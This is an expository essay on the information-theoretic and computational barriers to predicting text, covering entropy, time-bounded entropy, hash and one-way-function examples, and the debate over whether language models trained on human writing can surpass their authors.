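# Computational and informational barriers to predicting text

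## Predicting the next token, and three reasons it can be hard

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of writing, most of it by people. During training, the model mainly practices predicting the next token from the text so far, many billions of times. A token is a word or part of a word. Some tokens are easy to predict. After "the capital of France is", nearly all the probability belongs on "Paris". Other tokens can be hard to predict for three different reasons. The text so far may lack the information needed to determine the next token. It may contain that information, but in a form that no computer could feasibly extract. Or a computer could work the token out, but only with a lot of computation.

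These differences matter to a dispute about how capable a model can become by learning to predict human writing. One view is that it can at best match the people who wrote the text. The other is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, so training keeps rewarding improvement after the model matches those people. Whether training on a given text does this depends on why the text is hard to predict.

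### Scoring a prediction

We call the model the predictor and the person or process that produced the text the generator. At each position, the predictor assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, 10 bits if it was 1/1024, and 0 bits if it was 1.

Suppose the text is a transcript of rolls of a fair eight-sided die. The eight possible continuations are equally likely, and a predictor that gives each a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits per roll. Favouring one face increases the average loss. If the predictor gives one face a probability of 1/2 and divides the rest equally among the other seven, its loss is 1 bit when that face comes up and about 3.8 bits when it does not, an average of about 3.46 bits. The average loss is lowest when the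 predictor's probabilities match the real frequencies.

Training lowers this score by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss on the training text. Nothing else about the text affects the score, so every token counts equally, no matter how much work it took to produce.

### Entropy and excess

The lowest average loss that any predictor could reach from the same context, even with unlimited computation, is the entropy. For the die it is 3 bits. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, write the average loss as the sum of this entropy and an excess. If *p* is the true probability of each next token and *q* the predictor's, then

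$$\sum p \log_2 \frac{1}{q} \;=\; \sum p \log_2 \frac{1}{p} \;+\; \sum p \log_2 \frac{p}{q}$$

where the sums run over all possible next tokens. The left side is the average loss and the first term on the right is the entropy. The last term is the excess, which mathematicians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when *q* equals *p*. The bold guesser at the die had an entropy of 3 bits and an excess of 0.46.

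The entropy of the next token depends on the context, and a longer context can lower it. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) estimated how fast this happens in machine-written children's stories and in Wikipedia articles. They couldn't measure the entropy by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so they used the losses of trained models. Such a loss is an upper bound on the entropy, and the two become equal only with unlimited data and a large enough model. According to their fit, doubling the number of preceding tokens reduces the part of the entropy that context can remove by roughly a fifth in the stories and a sixth in the Wikipedia articles.

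A single loss figure does not show how much of the loss is excess and how much is entropy. Arora and Goyal use an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader is certain that the councilmen feared violence, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A predictor that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has a loss of 1 bit, all of it excess. On a coin flip, the same predictor would also have a loss of 1 bit, but all of it would be entropy. Arora and Goyal conclude that nobody can compute the excess from the text alone, and that one has to ask people. Asking people works for pronouns, but less well for text that people cannot predict either. Someone who looks at an encrypted message will call the next character random, although the original message and the key may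 determine it completely.

### Three barriers

Excess loss therefore has two parts, one that more computation would remove and one that no practical amount of computation would remove. These two parts and the entropy are the three barriers to prediction. Three texts in which the next token is always one of eight digits show how the barriers differ.

**Missing information** is the barrier when the context does not determine the token. The transcript of die rolls is a pure case. Past rolls give no information about the next one, so no predictor, however large, can get its average loss below 3 bits per roll.

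**Infeasible computation** is the barrier when the context determines the next token but no practical amount of computation can recover it. For example, a cryptographic pseudorandom generator could replace the die. This program expands a short secret seed into a long stream of random-looking digits. Once the transcript is long enough, only one seed fits it, and that seed determines every later digit. The entropy of the next digit is then zero, and a predictor with unlimited computation could find the seed by trying them all. But a 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so any predictor that someone could actually build would still have a loss of 3 bits per digit.

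**Limited computation** is the barrier when a feasible amount of computation would recover the token, but the predictor may not have it or use it. Suppose each line of a text gives a nine-digit number, followed by the remainder when the count of primes below that number is divided by eight. The number determines the remainder, so the remainder's conditional entropy is again zero. Counting the primes, which takes an ordinary computer seconds, reduces a predictor's loss on the remainder from 3 bits to zero. If the numbers vary widely in size, the average loss falls gradually as the computation budget grows.

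| Barrier | Entropy | Loss on a small budget | Loss on the largest practical budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Infeasible computation | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Costly computation | 0 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |

A weak predictor gets the same score on all three. Testing how it responds to more computation is the only way to distinguish the prime counts from the other two, and knowing how the digits arose is the only way to distinguish the die from the pseudorandom generator. Most real text mixes the barriers within a sentence or even a token.

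Two of the boundaries in the table are less sharp than they look. What counts as "practical" changes as computers improve, and a new algorithm can suddenly turn an infeasible problem into one that just takes a lot of computation. Some excess also comes from a shortage of training data. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that a model can use tokens far back in the context only once it has seen enough text to detect the faint correlations at that distance. More computing power helps with this only if it is also used to train the model on more text.

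The same difficulty affects attempts to measure the entropy of language from the way loss falls with scale. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fitted losses with a constant plus a term that shrinks as models grow, and read the constant as the entropy of the data and the shrinking term as the excess. Arora and Goyal read a later formula, fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, in the same way:

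$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The formula uses natural logarithms, so dividing the loss by 0.69 converts it to bits. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.86, of which only 0.25 is excess. Arora and Goyal use this to explain why a tiny improvement in total loss can accompany a large change in ability. In their explanation, the misunderstandings are part of the small excess, which roughly halves when both *N* and *D* grow tenfold.

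But the constant, 1.61, equals the entropy only if the model would learn the distribution of language perfectly as its size and data went to infinity together, an assumption Arora and Goyal state in a footnote. No model on the fitted curve makes progress on pseudorandom digits, so the loss from any such text in the training data is included in the 1.61, along with the loss from die rolls. The constant is better read as an estimate of the combined effect of missing information and infeasible computation.

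### Entropy for a predictor with limited computation

Shannon's entropy takes no account of computing cost, so it puts the pseudorandom digits and the prime counts in one class. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a version that depends on a budget. Their definition begins with a limit *T*: for data *n* bits long, a program may take at most *T*(*n*) steps. Let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of programs that keep to this limit and can do two things, namely compute the probability of any given string of *n* bits and draw random strings with those same probabilities. From this set, choose the program

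$$P^{\star} = \underset{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

*X* is the data, considered as a random draw from everything the generator might have produced. In machine learning it stands for a whole dataset, not a single token. |*P*| is the length of the program in bits. *P*(*X*) is the probability the program gives to the data, so the logarithm is its total loss, and the symbol 𝔼 takes the average over possible data. The sum in braces is the length of a message that first spells out the program and then uses it to transmit the data in compressed form. *P*★ is the program that makes the whole message shortest, and the two parts of the message are the two quantities of interest:

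$$S_T(X) = |P^{\star}|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^{\star}(X)}\right]$$

*H_T* is the time-bounded entropy, the loss that remains when the best short program that can run within the budget predicts the data. *S_T* is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), which Finzi and colleagues use to measure how much learnable structure the data contain. Dividing *H_T* by the number of tokens makes it comparable with the losses above. A conditional version for predicting one thing given another has the same form.

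The formula includes the program's length because otherwise a program could store an enormous table of precomputed answers and look them up quickly. Including the length also separates structure from noise. Die rolls have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a program of a few bits that treats all faces as equally likely predicts them as well as any program can. Text with a lot of learnable structure has high epiplexity because the best program for predicting it is long.

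Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom data is almost as hard to predict as coin flips for any predictor limited to polynomial time, the usual theoretical stand-in for "practical". If a generator stretches a random seed of *k* bits into *n* bits of output, the output's ordinary entropy is *k*, because the seed determines all of it. For polynomial-time predictors, the time-bounded entropy lies between *n* − 2 − *n*ε(*k*) and *n* + *c*, where *c* is a constant and ε(*k*) is the advantage an efficient test can have in telling the output from coin flips, which shrinks faster than any power of 1/*k*. The epiplexity is at most *c* + *n*ε(*k*), so there is almost nothing to learn. With a 256-bit seed and a million bits of output, the entropy would be 256 bits and the loss nearly a million bits, though strictly the theorem concerns what happens as *k* grows. It also assumes that such generators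 exist, which requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs. Cryptographers rely on one-way functions daily, but nobody has proved that they exist.

When text is hard to predict because prediction takes a lot of computation, its time-bounded entropy *H_T* falls as the time limit *T* grows. Finzi and colleagues show that this is the normal pattern under plausible assumptions about neural networks, but their definition guarantees only that the sum of *H_T* and the program length *S_T* never rises. *H_T* itself could rise if a larger *T* allowed a much shorter program that predicts slightly worse.

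The budget covers both training and use. Training a network of *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, and running it takes about 2*N* for each token it predicts. An earlier measure, V-entropy, limits only the computation used to make predictions. A single budget is closer to practice, but it doesn't distinguish between two causes of failure: a predictor may lack a skill because it didn't get the training that would have produced it, or it may have the skill but too few steps to apply it before it must predict the next token.

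Finzi and colleagues also looked for the different cases in training. They used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They applied a rule 48 times to a random row of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The first row determines the last, so the entropy of the last row given the first is zero for every rule. Under rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the loss dropped quickly and settled. Under rule 54, it kept falling slowly as the models received more computation, as expected when prediction requires a lot of computation. Under rule 30, whose patterns look chaotic, the models made no progress.

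Finzi and colleagues describe the rule 30 output as intractable to predict with limited computation. That is too strong if "intractable" means infeasible in the sense used above. Updating 64 cells 48 times takes 3,072 small steps, and a few lines of ordinary code would predict the last row perfectly. The models either failed to find that procedure or could not carry it out in the steps they had. Nobody can search through all programs, so the published estimates of time-bounded entropy come from trained networks and are upper bounds. A flat loss curve is consistent with all three barriers.

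### Can a predictor exceed the authors of its text?

Interest in these distinctions grew out of an informal argument that a language model trained on human text cannot exceed the people who wrote it, because it learns to imitate them and imitation cannot produce more than the original contains. Dwarkesh Patel put this argument to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, in a 2023 interview titled *Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever granted that it looks right "on the surface" and then disputed it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton make a more guarded argument. They accept that imitating humans reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but they see limits to relying on imitation alone. The original argument also has some mathematical support. The loss is lowest when the predictor's probabilities equal the generator's,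 so perfect training seems to end in a copy of the generator. Finzi and colleagues set out this reasoning in order to reject it.

In the best-known reply, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the writer it predicts. The writer only has to produce some text, while the predictor has to put high probability on that particular text. For instance, people make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake a given person will make takes a detailed understanding of that person. His other examples include lists in which a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a text) comes before the text, the results sections of scientific papers, and passages that their writers polished for days.

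A later example shows the gap in the copying argument more clearly. It comes from *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night. Johannes Kepler later used this data to work out the law behind the planet's motion, which Brahe never found. A model that had to predict each entry in Brahe's journal before he wrote it would score better the more exactly it could tell where Mars would be, and when the planet would seem to stop and move backwards across the sky. Gradient descent would strengthen whatever parts of the model were good at this, whether or not Brahe was good at it. Brahe and Mars together generate the journal, so a copy of Brahe alone would predict it poorly. Most of the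 loss here comes from the difficulty of the computation, and the rest comes from missing information about the errors in his measurements.

Another example in Yudkowsky's post lacks this structure. He imagines someone making up nonsense words, and a mind that has read everything the speaker has posted online and gives the next nonsense word a probability of 20%, a loss of 2.3 bits. Whether any mind could achieve a loss that low depends on how far the speaker's history determines the word. If it doesn't, the barrier is missing information, and more intelligence wouldn't help. Calling both this task and the Mars task "harder than being human" obscures the fact that thinking harder clearly helps only with the Mars task.

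His claim is also narrower than some readers thought. In the discussion under the post, he restated it as "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". This concerns what the task rewards and leaves open what a particular model will learn, as one of his critics there pointed out. Yudkowsky had made the same distinction in an earlier comment on a forum post, *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, writing that any limits on the system's intelligence come from the trainer and not from the loss. The book's supplement also treats whether present architectures, training methods and data are enough as a separate question.

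A model can also outperform the people who wrote its training data in ways that do not depend on any text being hard to predict. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They sampled at low temperature, which favours the most probable moves more strongly than the model's probabilities warrant. When players' blunders are unrelated to one another, this filters them out, much as the median of many guesses at an ox's weight is closer than most of the individual guesses. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that a model can draw on different specialists for different questions, and that it can combine pieces of knowledge that no single expert had all of. In answer to Patel, Sutskever said that one could ask a good enough predictor what a person of great insight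 would do, even if no such person exists.

In Yudkowsky's argument, superhuman cognition means reasoning or inference inside the predictor that the people who wrote the text could not have done themselves. Better output alone does not show this, since a chess model that merely avoids other people's blunders need not reason in ways they couldn't. A model that predicted the position of Mars from Brahe's earlier entries would be an example of superhuman cognition in this sense.

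Pressure could bring it about, where pressure means the fall in average loss that a reachable improvement in the predictor would bring. It depends on how many bits the improvement saves each time it applies and how often it applies. If one token in 100,000 were a prime-count digit of the kind described above, learning to count primes would save 3 bits on each of those tokens, or 0.00003 bits per token overall. The same number of die rolls or pseudorandom digits would create no pressure, because no reachable improvement would lower the loss on them. Not all pressure is towards superhuman cognition. The author of the prime-count text could do the calculation with a computer, whereas predicting where Mars would turn was beyond Brahe, even though he had the best observations in Europe.

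## A hash printed before its plaintext

Two examples in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* are easy to write and hard to predict only because of the order in which the writer prints their parts. Each line of the first example gives a hash and then the plaintext used to compute it. Each line of the second gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. The writer picks the plaintext or the primes, does a quick calculation, and prints the result before the inputs. A predictor reads from left to right, so it gets the result first and would have to run the calculation backwards to predict the inputs.

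A hash function converts a text of any length into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits. A computer can calculate the code in a tiny fraction of a second, and changing one character of the text changes the code beyond recognition. If the text is unpredictable, no publicly known method recovers it from the code much faster than guessing texts and hashing each one.

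Yudkowsky did not expect GPT models to succeed at either list. He used the hash list to compare language models with generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce samples that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. Even if the discriminator could check hashes, the generator could choose a plaintext, hash it and print both, but a language model has to predict the plaintext that someone else chose. In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that if the generator is given the start of a text and must complete it convincingly, its task is even harder than a language model's. If that start is a hash, the generator also has to find a matching plaintext.

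### The loss on one line

Suppose the plaintext is 128 random bits and the hash is 256 bits long. The plaintext determines the hash, so the line has 128 bits of entropy in either order. If the hash comes first, all 128 bits are in the hash. There are 2¹²⁸ plaintexts, so at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes can appear, and almost every hash that does appear comes from just one plaintext. A predictor with unlimited computation could compute which hashes can appear and, after reading one, almost always identify the plaintext.

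A feasible predictor can't tell which hashes can appear, so the hash looks like 256 coin flips and the predictor's loss on it is 256 bits. It then can't work out the plaintext from the hash, which adds another 128 bits of loss.

| Order on the page | Entropy | Loss of a feasible predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Hash, then plaintext | 128 + 0 = 128 bits | 256 + 128 = 384 bits |
| Plaintext, then hash | 128 + 0 = 128 bits | 128 + 0 = 128 bits |

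When the hash comes first, the excess loss is 256 bits, with 128 on the hash and 128 on the plaintext. When the plaintext comes first, there is no excess, because the predictor only has to compute the hash from the plaintext. A predictor that has read the whole line can always confirm that the two match, but by then its loss on both is fixed.

These figures are based on the idealisation that the hash function gives each plaintext an independent random code. Cryptographers often make this assumption, which is stronger than assuming that the function is hard to invert.

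In the prime list, if the smaller prime always comes first, the product determines both primes. For primes of about 300 digits, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find them in a practical amount of time, so a feasible predictor has a loss of hundreds of bits on the smaller prime. Once that prime is printed, the predictor can find the larger one with a single division, which takes little computation. When the primes are small, finding both is feasible. Given 3,599, a predictor that tried dividing by each prime in turn would reach 59 on the seventeenth attempt, and the other factor is 61.

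### Testing candidates

The plaintext of any hash is open to the same attack: guess a plaintext, hash it, and compare the result with the code on the page. Suppose there are *N* equally likely plaintexts, and the predictor has time to test *k* of them before it must give its probabilities. With probability *k*/*N* it finds the plaintext, gives it a probability of essentially 1, and has no loss. Otherwise *N* − *k* candidates remain, all still equally likely, and the loss is log₂(*N* − *k*). The average loss on the plaintext is therefore

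$$L(k) = \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)\log_2(N-k)$$

for any *k* smaller than *N*.

For a four-digit PIN, *N* is 10,000 and the loss without any tests is 13.3 bits. It falls to 11.8 bits after 1,000 tests, 6.1 bits after 5,000 and 1.0 bit after 9,000. After 9,999 tests it is zero, since only one candidate can be left. Each test reduces the loss, the first by about 0.0015 bits.

For a random 128-bit plaintext, *N* is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A million tests reduce the loss by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ bits, and a machine that tested 10¹⁸ candidates a second would need about 11 trillion years to test them all. The same hash function can therefore require a large but feasible amount of computation or an infeasible amount, depending on the plaintext. A predictor that tests only some of the possible PINs still gets part of the benefit, but it would gain practically nothing from any number of tests it could feasibly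 run on the 128-bit plaintext.

The PIN search reduces the loss further if the predictor does it before the line begins. Hashing all 10,000 codes would narrow the printed hash to 10,000 possibilities, which would cut the predictor's loss on it from 256 bits to 13.3. The predictor could then look up the PIN, so its loss on the whole line would equal the line's entropy. Real plaintexts are often harder to guess than a PIN but easier than 128 random bits. People choose some passwords far more often than others, so a predictor that tests the popular ones first gains most from its earliest tests.

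The formula assumes that the predictor has to predict the whole plaintext at once, but language models usually predict a long plaintext in pieces. Suppose the author prints the 128 bits as 32 characters of 4 bits each, and the predictor can test about a million candidates before every character. The search is hopeless at the start, but after 27 characters only 20 bits are still unknown, which leaves about a million candidates. The predictor can test them all and get the last five characters right. This shrinks the infeasible part of the plaintext from 128 bits to about 108. Each doubling of the number of tests would remove roughly one more bit, so no practical amount of computation comes close to removing all of it.

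Present language models could not recover a plaintext from its hash in the single pass through the network that produces a token. Yudkowsky estimated that GPT-4 can perform roughly 200 steps in sequence, or however many layers it has. SHA-256 alone mixes its input in 64 successive rounds, each made up of several operations. With PINs, a model can instead memorise pairs that it sees repeatedly. That would lower the loss on each memorised pair without teaching the model to compute the hash function or its inverse. Random 128-bit plaintexts practically never recur, so memorising them would not help with new lines.

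### What makes a function one-way

The estimates so far assume that no shortcut beats guessing. Cryptographers express a version of this assumption using one-way functions. A function *f* is one-way if a computer can calculate it in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time algorithm can invert it with more than a negligible chance of success. The algorithm receives *f*(*x*) for a random *n*-bit *x* and succeeds if it finds any input with the same output. A chance of success is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², or any other fixed power of 1/*n* as *n* grows.

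This definition is about what happens as *n* grows, so it can't settle how hard one particular 256-bit hash function is to invert.

A one-way function may still reveal much of its input. If *g* is one-way, so is a function that applies *g* to the first half of its input and prints the second half unchanged. A predictor could read that second half of the plaintext from the output. One-wayness alone therefore does not guarantee the table's 128-bit loss on the plaintext.

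Pseudorandom generators, which cryptographers can build from any one-way function, give stronger guarantees. By definition, no fast test can tell such a generator's output from coin flips. A fast predictor with a loss noticeably below 1 bit per bit of output would provide such a test, so no such predictor can exist. The theorem of Finzi and colleagues on pseudorandom data rests on this argument. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that, conversely, if no fast predictor can do noticeably better than chance on the next bit, then no fast test of any kind can tell the output from coin flips.

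Finzi and colleagues also prove a theorem about the order in which the two parts of a line appear. They take a one-way permutation, which is a one-way function that pairs each *n*-bit input with a different *n*-bit output. Let *X* be a random input and *Y* = *f*(*X*). Then for polynomial-time predictors

$$H(X \mid Y) + H(Y) \;>\; H(Y \mid X) + H(X) + \omega(\log n)$$

where *H* is time-bounded entropy. The left side is the loss when the output comes first, and the first two terms on the right are the loss when the input comes first. With unlimited computation, both would be *n* bits. The last term, ω(log *n*), is a gap that eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log *n*. Candidate testing makes clear why this matters. With *n*³ tests before each token, a predictor can recover the last 3 log₂ *n* bits of the plaintext, and with *n*⁵ tests the last 5 log₂ *n* bits. The theorem guarantees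 that no search of this kind closes the gap.

The theorem relies on Finzi and colleagues' definition, which requires a program to draw samples quickly as well as compute probabilities. Without the sampling requirement, a program could give a probability of 1 to the plaintext that matches the code and 0 to every other plaintext. Its loss would be zero, and it would only have to run *f* once to find the probability of a complete candidate. The requirement excludes this program because drawing a plaintext here means inverting *f*. A language model faces the same restriction because its loss depends on predicting the plaintext one token at a time. It must give a probability for the first token before it sees the others, and in general that means adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation.

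A polynomial-time model that fits the forward direction of a one-way function therefore can't satisfy Bayes' theorem. If it predicts hashes from plaintexts well, the probabilities it gives for plaintexts from hashes can't be consistent with those predictions. Trained networks also do worse in one direction than the other on some such pairs, as a later section describes.

### Writing the line from left to right

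An author can produce the hash list quickly because they know the plaintext while printing the hash. A standard language model has only the text so far, so it cannot learn to do the same.

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies this restriction. Its sequential sampler is a series of small programs, one for each token. Each program reads the text so far, makes fresh random choices and outputs the next token. In the basic version, it passes nothing else to the next program. The sampler's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real texts and its own, which is the same quantity as excess loss. A sampler doesn't have to be able to calculate its own probabilities, so limits on samplers cover a wider class than ordinary language models.

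Arnon and colleagues recount an early example from a 2023 blog post, in which Gabriel Wu observed that an efficient sampler working from left to right cannot produce a number followed by its prime factors unless factoring is easy. They extend the point to every one-way function *f*. If each line has the form (*f*(*X*), *X*), where *X* is a random *n*-bit string, every polynomial-size left-to-right sampler has an error of more than log₂ *n* bits.

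The proof turns a good sampler into an attack on the function. Suppose the error were at most log₂ *n*. An attacker who wanted to invert *f*(*x*) could put it at the start of the line, let the sampler continue, and take the continuation as a guess at *x*. On genuine lines, the plaintext always matches the code. Let *p* be the probability that the sampler's guess matches. A standard inequality limits how far any yes-or-no check can separate the sampler's lines from genuine ones, and here it gives

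$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p} \le \log_2 n$$

The guess would therefore be right with probability at least 1/*n*. This is far more often than a one-way function allows, so no such sampler exists.

According to a broader theorem, an efficient sampler can produce a text from left to right with small error exactly when the gap between the text's next-bit pseudoentropy and its entropy is small. Next-bit pseudoentropy is the entropy that the next bit appears to any efficient test to have, added up over all positions. In the idealised hash line, each of the 256 bits of the hash and 128 bits of the plaintext looks almost like a coin flip, so the pseudoentropy is close to 384 bits, although the entropy is 128. The theorem follows from work that Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng published in 2012. Arnon and colleagues state it precisely for token-by-token generation, including tokens longer than one bit.

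The theorem applies even to programs designed with full knowledge of how the text arises. So if the gap is large, better training or better-chosen training data would not remove the error. The programs would need more than polynomial computation or some source of information besides the text so far.

One such source is private memory. Arnon and colleagues prove that a sampler without private memory can imitate one with *k* bits of it, but the programs may have to be about 2^*k* times as large. This factor matches the earlier estimates for the hash list. An author who remembers a PIN while printing its hash uses about 13.3 bits of memory, which gives a factor of 10,000. For an author who remembers a random 128-bit plaintext, the factor is 3.4 × 10³⁸.

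A language model that can keep private notes or run code may therefore produce correct hash lists. It can choose a plaintext in its notes, compute the hash, and print the hash followed by the plaintext. This does not lower its loss on someone else's list, because the plaintext was never in its notes.

A sampler that may insert tokens anywhere can also produce the line by writing the plaintext first and then putting the hash in front of it, with no private memory and no error. For the usual hash list, reversing the line is enough. A long pseudorandom string is harder because it has no convenient end to start from. Arnon and colleagues show that no fixed order lets an efficient sampler reproduce such a string with negligible error, even with a small private memory that grows only like log *n*. They do construct one special generator whose output an insertion sampler can produce, because the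 generator hides the seed among bits that the sampler inserts later.

### Text that compresses well and predicts badly

The hash list also complicates the popular idea that language modelling is the same as compression. A standard method called arithmetic coding does turn any language model into a compressor whose average output is at most 2 bits longer than the model's average loss on the whole text. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) ask whether, conversely, a good compressor can always be turned into a good language model.

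A compressor can be used to predict the next letter of a text if it is monotone, which means that it preserves alphabetical order. In a dictionary, all the words that start with "th" are next to one another, and a monotone compressor gives them codes that are also next to one another. A program can find both ends of this block of codes by repeatedly halving the range it has to search, and the width of the block gives the total probability of texts that start with "th". Doing the same for "tha", "the" and so on gives the probability of each next letter.

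A compressor that is not monotone can shrink a hash list by deleting each hash and keeping the plaintext, from which anyone can recompute the hash. This reduces each line in the earlier example from 384 bits to 128, which is exactly its entropy. But lines whose hashes start with the same digits have plaintexts scattered over the whole range, so there is no block to measure. The compressor reads the entire line before it produces any output, while the language model has to predict the hash before it sees the plaintext.

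Mazor and colleagues prove that this can't be fixed if one-way functions exist. Their text has the same proportions as the hash example. A pseudorandom generator *G* stretches a random *n*-bit seed *x* into 2*n* bits, and the text is *G*(*x*) followed by *x*, which makes 3*n* bits with *n* bits of entropy. For any constant ε above zero and all sufficiently large *n*, every efficient next-token model has an excess loss of at least (1 − ε)*n* bits. The excess grows in proportion to the length of the text, even though the text can be compressed to *n* bits, its entropy.

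The proof again turns a good model into an attack, this time on the generator. The attack is a test that multiplies the probabilities the model gives to each bit of a 2*n*-bit string in turn. For random strings, this product is 2⁻²ⁿ on average. The test flags every string whose product is at least 2^*c* times that average, for some constant *c*, so it flags at most one random string in 2^*c*. If the model's excess were below (1 − ε)*n*, the test would flag close to a fraction ε/2 of the generator's outputs, or more. With a large enough *c*, it would flag the generator's outputs noticeably more often than random strings, which no fast test can do.

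For *n* = 128, the formula suggests an excess of about 128 bits, but the accounting for the hash line gave 256. The proof uses only the loss on the pseudorandom part, where a feasible model loses about 2*n* bits and the entropy is at most *n*. It guarantees no further excess from the seed, because some generators copy part of their seed directly into their output. The idealised hash function does not, which accounts for the other 128 bits. The theorem also holds only for "sufficiently large" *n*, so it does not establish either figure for an actual hash function.

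### If one-way functions do not exist

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve. As far as anyone knows, proving that P does not equal NP would not show that one-way functions exist, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases and still easy in typical ones, and a one-way function has to be hard to invert on typical inputs.

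If there are no one-way functions, much of the infeasible barrier disappears. Arnon and colleagues cite a 1990 paper by Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin for the consequence. If fast algorithms could invert every efficiently computable function on typical inputs, then any text that an efficient process can generate could also be sampled efficiently one token at a time. Arnon and colleagues call the hypothesis unreasonable, since it would make cryptography impossible, but add that there may be surprises. Mazor and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for predictors from a 1989 result by Impagliazzo and Michael Luby. In a world without one-way functions, every text from an efficient generator would have an efficient next-token model that is approximately optimal. (Strictly, this requires that there be no functions that are hard to invert even at just an infinite selection of input lengths.)

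In that world, a model could predict the hash list with a loss close to the list's entropy, and the difference between monotone and other compressors would largely vanish. The prediction might still be impractical, because an algorithm that takes *n*²⁰ steps counts as efficient in these theorems, and for *n* = 128 that is more steps than there are 128-bit plaintexts. But in principle, infeasible computation would no longer be a separate barrier from heavy computation, though the amount needed might be very large.

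The evidence that today's hash functions are secure is mostly that many people have tried to break them and failed. Such evidence can be misleading. Ronald Rivest designed MD5, a once widely used hash function, to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same hash, but in 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found such pairs. Their attack did not recover plaintexts from hashes, but it illustrates that people can judge infeasibility only against the algorithms they know.

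### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

Even if inverting a hash is infeasible, the implications for language models are unclear. Christiano raised this problem in April 2023 in his comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He agreed that a perfect loss is much harder to reach than human ability, and that training could therefore produce systems far beyond humans. But he saw little meaning in calling text prediction harder than being human when models are nowhere near a perfect loss and can keep improving almost indefinitely. He thought that matching GPT-4's loss on text prediction was probably much easier than matching human performance on the human task.

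When another commenter asked why the difficulty of the task should not matter, Christiano compared the task to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a widely used encryption system. Perfect play requires breaking RSA, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted move and picks at random still wins a third of the time, so the existence of such a player is not interesting evidence of its intelligence.

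The opponent's move has three equally likely values, so a player who can't decrypt it has a loss of about 1.58 bits per round. Every feasible player has the same loss, whether it is a simple program or a brilliant mathematician. The analogy depends on the random padding that RSA encryption adds to each message in practice. Anyone can encrypt a message with RSA, so if the same move always gave the same encrypted text, a player could encrypt all three moves and see which one matched, as in the PIN search but with only three candidates.

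One defence of the hash example is that it was meant to correct a different mistake. A commenter called BabyBeluga, writing a few hours before Christiano's analogy, described skilled Google engineers who believed that a network trained on human text must stop at human level. The hash example changed their minds. It works as an answer to that belief because it shows that reaching the lowest possible loss on human text can require abilities that no human has. Tom Shlomi made the point more generally in the same thread. Some texts could list the outputs of logical circuits before the inputs that produced them, and a perfect predictor of those texts could solve any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Shlomi did not expect any real model to achieve this, but attributed that to the limits of training methods, architectures and the physical universe rather than to the loss function.

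Christiano's objection applies to the further step of inferring what a model will learn from the difficulty of its task. Jan Kulveit, another researcher in the discussion, made a similar complaint about the prime list. He argued that a predictor with limited resources has to use them where they reduce its error, so the existence of very hard predictions does not indicate what it will learn. He noted that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, which reveals little about what people can do. The lottery is unpredictable because information is missing, rather than because the computation is infeasible as with the prime list, but the difference does not matter for a learner that cannot make progress on either.

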